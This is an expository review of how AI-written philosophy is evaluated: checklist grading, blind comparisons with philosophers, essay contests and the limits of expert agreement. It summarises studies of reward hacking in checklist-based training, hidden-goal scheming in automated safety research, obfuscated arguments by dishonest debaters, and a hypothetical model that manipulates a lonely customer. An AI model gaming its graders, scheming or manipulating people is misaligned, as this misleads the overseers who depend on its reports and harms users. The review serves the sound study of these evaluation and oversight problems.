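Vague criteria leave too much to the grader's judgment. To mark "addresses the main objection", the grader has to decide which objection is the main one and whether a weak reply counts as addressing it. Two philosophers who disagree about the essay will probably disagree about this item as well. The expert can replace it with something more specific, such as "considers that people may refuse because they fear change". Graders will agree more often on that item, but an essay can meet it with one careless sentence and no good reasoning.

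Some of the best results with checklists come from letting the grader use judgment. Gunjal and colleagues compared a weighted sum of checklist items with having the grader read the checklist and give one overall rating from 1 to 10. The overall rating worked better, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially "brittle". The checklist seems useful there as a reminder of what to look for rather than as a replacement for the grader's judgment.

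### Training on the checklist

Developers also use checklist scores as a reward in training. The model writes several responses to a question, a grader scores them against the checklist, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This method otherwise needs answers that a program can check. Checklists let developers use it for essays and advice as well.

Scoring answers against a written checklist can train a model better than giving them an overall rating alone. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out of training. The model scored 23.9% when the grader used in training only rated responses from 1 to 10, and 34.8% when that grader also used physicians' checklists. HealthBench is itself scored with checklists, so some of this gain may come from learning what checklists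 reward. But in a separate experiment, training with science checklists improved results on a multiple-choice science test by up to 7% in relative terms, and a model can't raise its score on that kind of test by mentioning more things.

The more recent *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how the same training can go wrong. A model trained on medical checklists improved on criteria about coverage but got worse on physicians' criteria held out from training. The same grader marked the same responses on both, so the difference came from the criteria. After training, the model wrote four times as much, and its answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters yet failed both of the physicians' criteria. When two model graders compared responses from before and after training without a checklist, one preferred the earlier response in about two thirds of pairs and the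 other in nearly all. In dialogue and creative writing, however, both preferred the trained model, so the damage depends on the subject.

A more careful grader only partly solves the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes. A weak grader may mark criteria as met when they aren't, and a stronger grader makes fewer of these mistakes. But the checklist may leave out qualities such as relevance and conciseness, so a model can raise its score while those qualities get worse. Even with strong graders, the trained model won on the checklist but lost when similar graders judged the responses as a whole.

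*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a way to check for this during training. Every 20 steps, the training grader and a stronger model from another company score the same responses to unfamiliar tasks. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training grader's mistakes. The comparison can't reveal what the checklist leaves out, because both graders use the same one.

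The meaning of a philosophy essay's checklist score therefore depends partly on how the model was trained. A writer who considers whether people refuse the pleasure machine out of fear has ordinarily thought about the objection, so the criterion is informative. But a model trained on such checklists may include the sentence because it earns 2 points. To find out, researchers would need experts who haven't seen the checklist to compare the model's essays from before and after that training.

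## The case for comparing finished work with that of human researchers

When a philosopher submits a paper to a journal, the editor sends the whole paper to experts on the subject, usually without the author's name, and asks them whether it is good enough to publish. The experts rarely mark it against a checklist. On one view, researchers should test AI models the same way, by mixing essays by models with essays by philosophers and having experts judge them all under blind review, without being told who or what wrote each one.

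A reviewer who reads a whole essay can reward one decisive argument that no checklist anticipated. The human essays provide a baseline, which the test by Kierans and colleagues lacked. If reviewers prefer a model's essays to professors' half the time, the model writes about as well as the professors, at least by the reviewers' standards. Hiding who wrote each essay also stops reviewers from marking one up or down because a machine wrote it.

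### Mistaken for Dennett

The best-known early experiment tested whether people could tell a model's answers from a philosopher's. In 2022 Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on most of the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had agreed to take part. According to Splintered Mind's *Results* (2022), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, they wanted to know whether the model could answer philosophical questions much as Dennett would. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Participants then saw all five answers to each question and tried to pick out Dennett's.

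In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Strasser report that 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected at least 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while members of the public did little better than chance.

Suppose an expert recognises Dennett's answer in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest. Then

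k + 0.2 × (1 − k) = 0.51

and k is about 0.39. On this simple model, the experts really knew which answer was his less than half the time. That was a striking result for GPT-3, but it is a result about imitation. If the model had found a flaw in Dennett's theory of consciousness and explained it clearly, an expert would have known at once that Dennett hadn't written it, and the best answer of the five would have failed the test. A vague answer in his tone of voice could pass without containing any argument. The result also depends on who is judging, since the same answers that experts could often identify got past almost everyone else.

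### Three years of blind ratings

In later experiments, people judged which answer was better instead of which was human. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), Meng, Ye and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison three years in a row. They began with a group of 16 philosophy scholars and students, a few of whom later dropped out. Each year, the group proposed questions they thought would best separate human answers from a model's. Eleven philosophers with doctorates answered one question each, and a model answered all of them. The first group then rated the anonymised answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, using a rubric they had written together.

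| Year | Model | Model's average | Philosophers' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 | −0.60 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 | −0.07 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 | +0.44 |

In 2025 the model was ahead on all six qualities. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 against 3.6). Accuracy, clarity and coherence together account for nearly 60% of its overall lead, so fluent writing may explain much of it. But the raters also scored the model higher on argumentative rigor (4.4 against 3.9) and philosophical depth (4.1 against 3.7).

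The scores are less reliable than they look. The same eleven philosophers scored almost half a point higher in 2025 than in 2023, probably more because the questions changed or the raters became more generous than because the philosophers improved, so only differences within a year mean much. Each philosopher answered one question each year, so the human average for a year is based on about eleven answers. Those questions may have been easier or harder than the others the model answered. Nine of the sixteen raters were students when the study began, and Meng and colleagues report no significance tests.

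Each participant also received 40 yuan a year, or about $6. A quick answer written for $6 doesn't show what a professor can do in a paper she has revised for a year. The study therefore supports the claim that GPT-4.5 could write short answers that philosophers and students rate above a professor's quick ones, but it doesn't show that the model could match professional research.

University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a blind comparison in law that had a similar result. Sixteen American law professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind that first-year students ask about contracts. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing the source. They chose the AI answer as more useful to students 75% of the time, according to a Reuters story quoted in UCLA Faculty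 Association's *Straws in Wind Part 376* (2026), and the AI systems did about as well as the professor with the highest ratings. Legal questions often have no single right answer, so this is a fairly close parallel. But answering a student's question about contracts takes a clear account of what lawyers already think, not the new ideas expected of a paper in a philosophy journal.

### What the raters said they valued

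Meng and colleagues also interviewed the raters every year, and the raters' comments moved in the opposite direction from their scores. In 2023 most of them resisted the technology, and one professor called ChatGPT "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 they mostly treated it as a research assistant. By 2025 they objected on principle, saying that a model has no life of its own from which philosophical problems could arise, and that it never questions the framework of the questions it is given. A later version of the paper, quoted in Weinberg's *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026), describes participants who "sharpened the boundaries" around genuinely philosophical thinking as they came to know the systems better. The same people had given the model higher marks for originality than they gave the professors.

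Participants may have changed their criteria defensively. The researchers prefer the explanation that the study made participants think harder about what philosophy is. Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, suspects that both explanations are partly right.

The interviews and the scores may also conflict less than they seem to. One participant said that a model, when challenged on its argument about free will, repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. This complaint concerns how a model responds to objections. In the blind test, the model answered every question in a fresh session, so the raters never saw it defend an argument. A finished text can hide this weakness in people as well as in models.

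A blind test can't address some of the other complaints. If philosophy has to come out of lived experience, it matters who wrote the essay, and blinding hides that. Chiodo (2026), in *What AI philosophers lack*, argues that AI philosophy can't substitute for human philosophy. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) values philosophy as a way to reach psychological and social liberation, which involves thinking for oneself. Someone with this view can accept that a model's essay contains a better argument and still see no reason to want the essay. This is a fair point about the purpose of philosophy, but it has little bearing on whether the argument is good, which is what people who want AI to help with safety research need to know.

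A different objection does concern the argument's quality. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) holds that an expert's authorship of a text is evidence that the view is worth thinking about, and would be even if a model had produced exactly the same words. Readers can't check everything, so they reasonably use what they know about the author. But how much an expert's name should count depends on how much better experts' texts are, and readers can find that out only by judging texts without the names. The objection explains why a reader might prefer the human essay outside a test, and gives researchers a reason to hide the author during one.

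### Research ideas and research papers

The largest blind comparison of research ideas comes from computer science. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language technology researchers. Forty-nine of them each wrote a proposal for a new project, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the proposals in a similar style, to keep reviewers from identifying the source by the prose. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

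| | Human ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by the model | Model's ideas, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The reviewers found the model's ideas clearly more novel than the human researchers' ideas. But the ideas the model selected as its best scored only 0.17 higher overall, which could easily be chance. The lead grew to 0.66 when one of the researchers running the study selected the model's best ideas by hand, so most of it came from that person's selection.

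The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 participants thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their own past ideas. Researchers are reluctant to give away a project they hope to publish, so the study compared a model's best ideas with ideas that people were willing to give up.

Reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and checked whether the second group agreed with the first about which ideas were among the best and worst. The two groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A single review of a single idea therefore carries almost no information, and only averages over many reviews can show a difference. The ratings also predicted results poorly, because the model's ideas lost their lead once other researchers had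 carried out the projects.

Kirgis and colleagues tested completed research, rather than ideas alone, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning projects and had the researchers behind each project judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the projects, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

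Few reviewers are better informed than people who have just spent months on the same question, and since nobody had published the answers, the agents couldn't have learned them in training. But such reviewers can't be blind, because a researcher knows that a paper on her unpublished question isn't her own, and she may judge it by how closely it follows her own approach. The study also covers only two projects. It is still useful alongside Si and colleagues' study because it shows that agents can do the technical work and still fail to convince an expert that the research as a whole is good.

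### A contest and a prize

In September 2026, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore launched a competition for essays written mainly by AI (Daily Nous, *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*). According to *AI Philosophy Competition*, entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October. They could give the AI some guidance, but had to explain in a separate report how they produced the essay. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and at least ten other philosophers. First prize is $3,000, and $5,000 is set aside for creative methods. The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

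With judges of this calibre, the contest should show how good the best AI-written philosophy currently is. But every essay comes mainly from a model, and the judges know it, so they can compare the winner only with human essays they remember. Mixing in a few unpublished essays by philosophers, without labels, would have allowed a direct comparison. The reports on method may be as valuable as the ranking, since studies of AI writing often leave unclear how much a person contributed.

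The Marc Sanders Foundation's new prize is closer to blind review in one way, because authors must remove anything that would reveal who they are, whether a model helped them, or which model it was. The prize will run for a single year alongside the foundation's usual prize in the philosophy of mind, and it allows AI assistance without requiring it (Weinberg, 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*). A judge could therefore be reading an essay written by a person alone or one written largely by a model.

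However, authors decide for themselves whether to count their paper as AI-assisted. A philosopher who works without AI also has little reason to enter the second competition instead of the first, so the judges may have few purely human essays for comparison. If an assisted essay wins, AI could have helped with anything from a few sentences to most of the argument.

### Recognisable prose

As with LMCA's critiques, prose can show that a model wrote a text even when the model's name is hidden. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) describes reviewing a computer science paper that was plainly written by a model. Its sentences were long chains of semicolons and dashes, and it inflated trivial details while leaving important information to the appendices. A reviewer who recognises such a paper may mark it down because a model wrote it.

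Style can also help a model. The Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo gave students 30 minutes to write about what should take priority in a democracy when experts and the majority disagree. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Students get AI boost in writing, blow to recall* reports that a panel of five experts gave an average of 81.6 points to the students who used AI and 68.8 to those who didn't. The gap was widest for expression, at more than 21 points. One judge, a professor of literature, assumed that clumsy essays were written by humans and polished ones by AI, and said the scores came out as he expected. He associated polish with both AI and higher marks.

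These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody can say in general which is stronger. In the study by Meng and colleagues, the raters were sceptical of AI by 2025 and still scored its answers higher. If they recognised the model's prose, any penalty they applied was too small to change that result. But they may have mistaken smooth prose for rigor, and the researchers describe no attempt to match the answers for style or length. Si and colleagues did try to remove differences in style, by having a model rewrite the text. This is riskier in philosophy, where the model may change a qualification on which the whole argument depends.

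### The best of many drafts

A model can write a hundred essays in the time a philosopher needs for one, so whoever runs the test has to decide which of the model's essays to use. Suppose the quality of the model's essays follows a bell curve, and the average essay by a philosopher is one standard deviation better than the model's average. A typical essay by the model will then usually be worse than the philosopher's. But the best of ten essays by the model will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the model's mean, which is about half a standard deviation better than the philosopher's average.

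Somebody has to find that best essay, though. If the selector's ratings correlate with true quality at only 0.5, the average gain from choosing among ten is

0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77

and the philosopher stays ahead. The result of the comparison now depends on how well the selector judges essays. If the selector is another model, this seems fair, because the whole system would work the same way in use and researchers can report what it cost. If a philosopher does the selecting, the system's score includes her judgment. In Si and colleagues' study, the human selector added more to the overall score than the model's ideas had gained over the human ones in the first place.

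The choice of human work can distort a comparison too. The creator of the question *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* on the prediction site Manifold planned to have three people with some training in philosophy rank ideas by how much they impressed them. Each judge would read short summaries of three ideas from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and one from an AI. The creator would choose the AI's idea to give the AI the best chance. A commenter objected that whoever chose the encyclopedia entries could help the AI by picking dull ones or writing dull summaries. The objection applies to most of the experiments here, because a professor's quick answer, or an idea she was willing to give away, is easier to beat than her best paper.

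### What a published article shows

An AI-written paper that gets into a good journal has presumably competed with philosophers' best work. In 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis and worked with Claude like a "heavy-handed supervisor" with a PhD student. He narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors, edited some of the writing and approved the drafts.

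This shows that Claude can do much of the work on a publishable philosophy paper with close supervision. It doesn't show that Claude could have written one alone, because choosing a thesis worth defending and noticing which arguments fail may be the hardest parts. Thornley and Goodsell's contest covers a wider range. Weinberg (2026) reports in *A Request from an AI* that one would-be entrant, an AI agent called Clips, had written an essay of about 2,300 words and was having trouble with the rule that every entry needs a human custodian. Clips's essay and Goldstein's article are both "AI-written philosophy", but they are evidence about different abilities.

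One acceptance is also hard to interpret without knowing how many AI-generated papers journals rejected. Strohmaier says that journals now receive significant numbers of these papers, and that their quality is dubious. One good article from a thousand such papers would be much weaker evidence that AI models reason well than one from three attempts. Strohmaier is optimistic about AI in philosophy, but as of October 2026 he knew of no well-documented case in which an AI system had solved a philosophical problem.

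Journals have probably published far more AI-written text than they intended to. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran detection software on a sample of 11,954 philosophy papers from 2021 to 2026. He estimates that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, although Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the detector and the threshold. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that models produced the reasoning in those papers. A philosopher may have worked out an argument herself and then asked a model to tidy up her English.

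The estimate does create a problem for future experiments. If philosophers now often write with AI, researchers can't assume that an essay with a philosopher's name on it was written without AI. A model might then appear to match human philosophers partly because the supposedly human essays came from a similar model. Using papers from before 2022 would avoid this problem, but current models were probably trained on many of them.

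Acceptance is also a poor measure of soundness in the logician's sense, in which a sound argument is valid and has only true premises. A good journal may publish one article arguing that the dead can be harmed and another arguing that they can't. At least one of these arguments must be unsound, but the referees may have been right to accept both, because they judge whether a paper is competent, original and interesting enough for other philosophers to want to answer it. A referee can recommend an ingenious paper while thinking that its main argument fails.

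## The case that agreement with graders does not show soundness

Journal referees, LMCA's raters and checklist writers can only reward what they recognise as good reasoning. Sceptics infer that a high score shows that experts approve of a model's arguments, but not whether those arguments are sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), gives the most detailed argument of this kind. It is about handing safety research over to AI agents and doesn't discuss philosophy tests, but most of its reasoning applies to any work that people have to judge without an answer key.

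### How errors can add up to false confidence

Bowkis and colleagues criticise a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making the next, more capable agents safe. Each time, people and agents combine the research into an estimate of how likely the next agent is to be scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be far too low even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

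Bowkis and colleagues first claim that much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge. Some tasks without clear criteria are still easy to judge. For example, people recognise a picture of a bus even though they can't define exactly what makes it one. Judging what an honesty test on today's models shows about a far more capable model is much harder. In the historical example Bowkis and colleagues give, 19th-century physicists agreed that light waves needed a medium, the aether, and were wrong.

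Physicists gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. The next premise is that safety research can't count on such corrections, because an overly optimistic estimate may lead people to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* compares this to testing a drug. Trying it in a petri dish is safe but may mislead, while giving it to a patient tells researchers more but may kill the patient. Philosophers get even less feedback, though their mistakes are rarely so dangerous.

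Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to notice than human errors. Suppose an agent makes 20 kinds of mistake, and reviewers can spot 15 of them. Training on the reviewers' approval will tend to remove those 15 and leave the five they miss, so the work will look cleaner than it is. Agents can also make mistakes that a human colleague probably wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

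The last step concerns how people combine results, and it would matter even if every single paper were careful. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how agents behave. Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that before anyone reads the papers, the agent is as likely as not to be scheming. If it isn't, every paper will be reassuring. If it is, each paper still has a 50% chance of being reassuring. A reader who treats the papers as independent calculates

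P(scheming) = 0.5¹⁰ / (1 + 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.001

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, and that all ten papers would then be reassuring whatever the agent is like. The probability becomes

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰) / (1 + 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.17

A hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely change this.

Experiments on questions with known answers suggest that AI systems' errors overlap. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same, and also found more overlap between models from the same developer. Some of this overlap may be harmless, since better models may favour wrong answers that are closer to the truth. But when errors overlap, several models can agree without adding much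 evidence, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) concludes about models that act as judges.

All this shows that false confidence is possible, but not how likely it is. People who know that AI-generated research contains hidden errors can trust it less, and then the main harm would be slow progress. But they would have to reduce their trust by roughly the right amount. In the example, they would need to know that the papers share a theory and that the theory has a 20% chance of being wrong.

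### Flaws that nobody can find

Graders often depend on critics to point out flaws, but sometimes a critic can't find the flaw either. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

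In a simple example adapted from one of theirs, a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime without finding its divisors. A dishonest debater insists that it is prime and splits this claim into a huge number of smaller ones, each that no divisor lies in a certain short range below the number's square root. All but one of these smaller claims are true. A judge who checks a few of them will almost certainly find nothing wrong, and the honest debater can't tell her which one is false.

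Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why her own proof is much easier to check. But they were able to build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, where the honest arguments were also long and complicated. The dishonest debater keeps adding claims that an honest debater might plausibly make, and that have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough of these, the dishonest debater has several false claims to build on.

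A somewhat similar argument from ancient philosophy starts with the premises that ten thousand grains of sand make a heap and that taking one grain away from a heap still leaves a heap. Applying the second premise 9,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Nearly everyone rejects this conclusion because it is absurd, but philosophers still disagree about where the argument goes wrong. If the conclusion were an unfamiliar claim about AI safety, a careful reader might accept it because she couldn't fault any of the steps.

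Cooper and colleagues think obfuscation matters at least as much in philosophy as elsewhere, and say they included the clarity rating in LMCA partly to deal with it. That rating can catch vague writing, but each step in the argument about the heap is clear, and a critique with an error hidden in a long chain of clear steps could likewise get full marks for clarity.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which such arguments should lose. One debater breaks her argument into claims, and the other gives each claim a probability. The first debater then has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If nobody can find the flaw in her argument, the second debater can give her claims low probabilities, and she won't be able to show which of them is too low.

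The drawback is that correct arguments also lose if their conclusions depend on tiny differences in how likely each step is. If an argument needs five independent steps and each drops from certain to 99% likely, the conclusion is still 95% likely. With a hundred steps, it is only 37% likely. A judge of philosophy should probably distrust the second argument anyway. Experts can also easily miss an error. An earlier version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem was wrong because of a faulty definition, which three of the current authors found and corrected. They could demonstrate the error to everyone's satisfaction because it was in mathematics.

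### Being able and being disposed

Even a perfect grader can assess only what a model does in the test. Carlsmith distinguishes between an AI's capability to do philosophy that people would endorse on reflection and its disposition to do it. He expects very advanced AI to have the capability by default, since a system that is better than people at everything can also predict how they would extend their concepts to new cases. He thinks the main challenge is getting it to use that capability.

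One of Carlsmith's main examples is manipulation. Suppose a test asks whether a certain emotional appeal would manipulate a lonely customer, and the model gives an answer that an ethics professor would admire. Later, it uses the same appeal to sell a subscription. The high score was accurate evidence of what the model could do, but not of how it would behave. A low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability, because a capable model can do badly when the prompt is poor. The model also can't always settle whether an appeal is manipulative by asking people. Carlsmith points out that their answer may depend on how the model words the question, so the choice of wording may itself be manipulative.

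Carlsmith suggests training on examples in which an agent meets a philosophical problem while doing something else. Test designers could similarly hide the problem in an ordinary task, which would reveal more about the model's disposition as long as the model didn't realise it was being tested. The distinction matters less for some uses. Asking a model to criticise a safety plan is much like giving it the test, so a good score is more relevant there than to how the model treats a customer.

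### When the experts share a mistake

Barnes and Christiano think that without ground truth, any system of rewards is likely to favour what "sounds plausible to human supervisors" over what the model itself believes. Benchmarks have a similar problem. Suppose experts judge 100 arguments as good or bad, and get ten wrong because of an intuition they all share. A model that copies the experts, mistakes included, scores 100. A model that judges every argument correctly scores 90, and so does a model that agrees with the experts except for ten random blunders. The score can't distinguish these last two models, and training on the experts' ratings would teach both to make the experts' mistakes. Adding more raters wouldn't help if they had all learned the same mistake from the same teachers.

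Logical positivism illustrates how graders in philosophy could agree with each other and still be wrong. Positivists held, roughly, that a statement is meaningless unless either it is true by definition or experience could count for or against it. A panel of positivists in the 1930s would have agreed that most arguments about God deserved a very low score for clarity. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it plausible that philosophers now know that positivism is false. If so, a model that rejected positivism in 1935 would have been right but done badly on the panel's benchmark.

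The objection has less force when experts would change their minds after reading a good argument. LMCA's raters read each critique before they judge it, so a model that finds a decisive argument against their view has a chance to convince them. Gettier's counterexamples convinced most philosophers fairly quickly. The harmful mistakes are the ones raters still make after reading the argument, and nobody can tell from the ratings how many there are.

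One could also reply that in ethics there may be no truth beyond what people would endorse on reflection, a possibility Carlsmith takes seriously. If so, experts can't all be wrong the way physicists were wrong about the aether. But their verdict after ten minutes with a critique may still differ from the one they would reach after years of reflection.

### What could help the graders

Critiques and debates can help graders catch mistakes that they would recognise if somebody pointed them out. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges weren't experts, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. After they read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.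 A single adviser who argued for one answer made no significant difference. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than a single adviser, using claims about COVID-19.

The gain in Carro and colleagues' study is useful, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, and guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Results were mixed when weaker models were the judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall may be due to chance.

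All of these questions had known answers, so the results may not carry over to philosophy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate why debate should work for software: two systems that disagree about a large program can narrow their dispute until it depends on which version of a library is installed, and a person can look that up. A debate about the pleasure machine is more likely to end at whether refusing it is irrational, which the judge can only decide by intuition. Bowkis and colleagues likewise expect some of the smaller questions in a debate about safety research to remain matters of judgment. They add that existing forms of debate can't properly combine pieces of evidence that share an uncertain assumption. Debate therefore addresses the worry about overlooked errors much better than the worries about shared intuitions and the ten papers, which it addresses poorly.

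Cooper and colleagues reply that in philosophy it's unclear what the alternative to weighing arguments is, other than not using AI at all. This is a good answer to anyone who would give up on measurement, but Bowkis and colleagues call for better ways of measuring how agents perform on such tasks. They can't completely distrust human judgment either, because they expect readers to be able to judge their own paper's argument, which no experiment has settled.

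Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic. In his guest post for Forethought, a research organisation, he gives odds of about 60% that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. He argues that philosophy needs no slow physical experiments and that advanced AI could do a great deal of work on inventing better methods. He adds that people seem to know some philosophical truths even though evolution selected them for reproduction, not philosophy, so whatever gave them this knowledge might work for AI too. This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody can learn without feedback, though a sceptic will ask how he can tell which philosophical beliefs are knowledge. He also admits that if an AI starts from the wrong intuitions, better reasoning might only make its beliefs more consistent and still leave it in error.

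One of his proposals depends on arguments being easier to grade than to produce. Philosophers would grade AI systems on competence instead of agreement until the best systems were somewhat better than the philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. This could work for arguments that graders can appreciate but couldn't have thought of. It is less helpful when an argument overlooks an important objection, since graders who couldn't have thought of the objection may not notice that it's missing. It also doesn't remove an intuition that the philosophers share, because each generation of systems can pass it on to the next. He suggests looking for conclusions that different systems reach, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they make the same errors.

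Another proposal, which Bentham's Bulldog credits to Carl Shulman, addresses shared mistakes more directly. Developers would train several systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would then ask about philosophy using the system that did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, so philosophers' opinions would play no part in choosing it. But Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the right way to reason about forecasts may not be the right way to reason about ethics. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem for all training on easier tasks, because someone has to be able to judge the harder task to confirm that success carries over.

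One proposal is to study the problem on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and on finished research projects too recent for the model to have seen. Researchers could use the first kind to measure how many errors non-experts miss and how much debate helps them. Neither kind would reveal a mistake that all the experts share.

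## Do experts agree enough to set the standard?

The worry that experts all make the same mistakes assumes that they agree. Cooper and colleagues tested this on critiques from LMCA and found that the experts who rated them agreed fairly well even before they talked to each other. Baig and colleagues tested it on proposals for AI safety research and found that the researchers who scored them agreed, at first, about as often as they would by chance.

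### Six raters and 52 critiques

Cooper and colleagues drew a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four experts rated all of them, Lukas Gloor rated 43 and Lukas Finnveden rated 23, all without seeing each other's ratings. The raters then discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings, spending seven to eight hours in two meetings and some more time in writing. The instructions told them to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not just because others disagreed.

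The team measured how far each rater was from the final average rating, using the same custom loss it uses for models, where lower is better.

| | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

This comparison favours the raters, because each rater's own final rating makes up about a fifth of the final average, which doesn't include GPT-5's ratings. If we compared each rater only with the others, the distances after discussion would be roughly 0.07 to 0.09, still about half of GPT-5's. But the rater who started furthest away could have been as much as 0.16 from the others, which is hardly better than GPT-5.

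A comparison without this problem uses Emery Cooper's first ratings as the standard. Oesterheld's distance from them was 0.139 on the 209 critiques they had both rated, Nguyen's was 0.151 on 103 critiques, and Kastner's was 0.159 on 127. GPT-5, the best model of September 2025, had a distance between 0.204 and 0.211 on the same three sets. The other experts were therefore between a fifth and a third closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. This is real agreement, but models needed to improve only a little to match a human expert, and they have improved since. The team wrote that the top models were getting close to expert performance, and it planned to have more critiques rated twice.

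### What the raters disagreed about

Most large initial disagreements arose because raters interpreted the text or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Some were simple mistakes, and raters who differed widely on correctness had often misjudged by eye what share of the claims was true. A few disagreements were about substance, such as whether a line of argument basically worked.

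Discussion reduced nearly all the large disagreements to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters. This is a generous standard, since one rater could still give a critique 0.4 (middling) while another gave it 0.7 (good). When raters differed by less than 0.3 in the middle of the strength scale, they sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason for the difference. Near the ends of the scale, they could usually explain even the difference between 0.01 and 0.1.

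Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible. The overall scores for the other two were:

| | Emery Cooper | Kastner | Nguyen | Oesterheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique about freedom | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Critique about relocation | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

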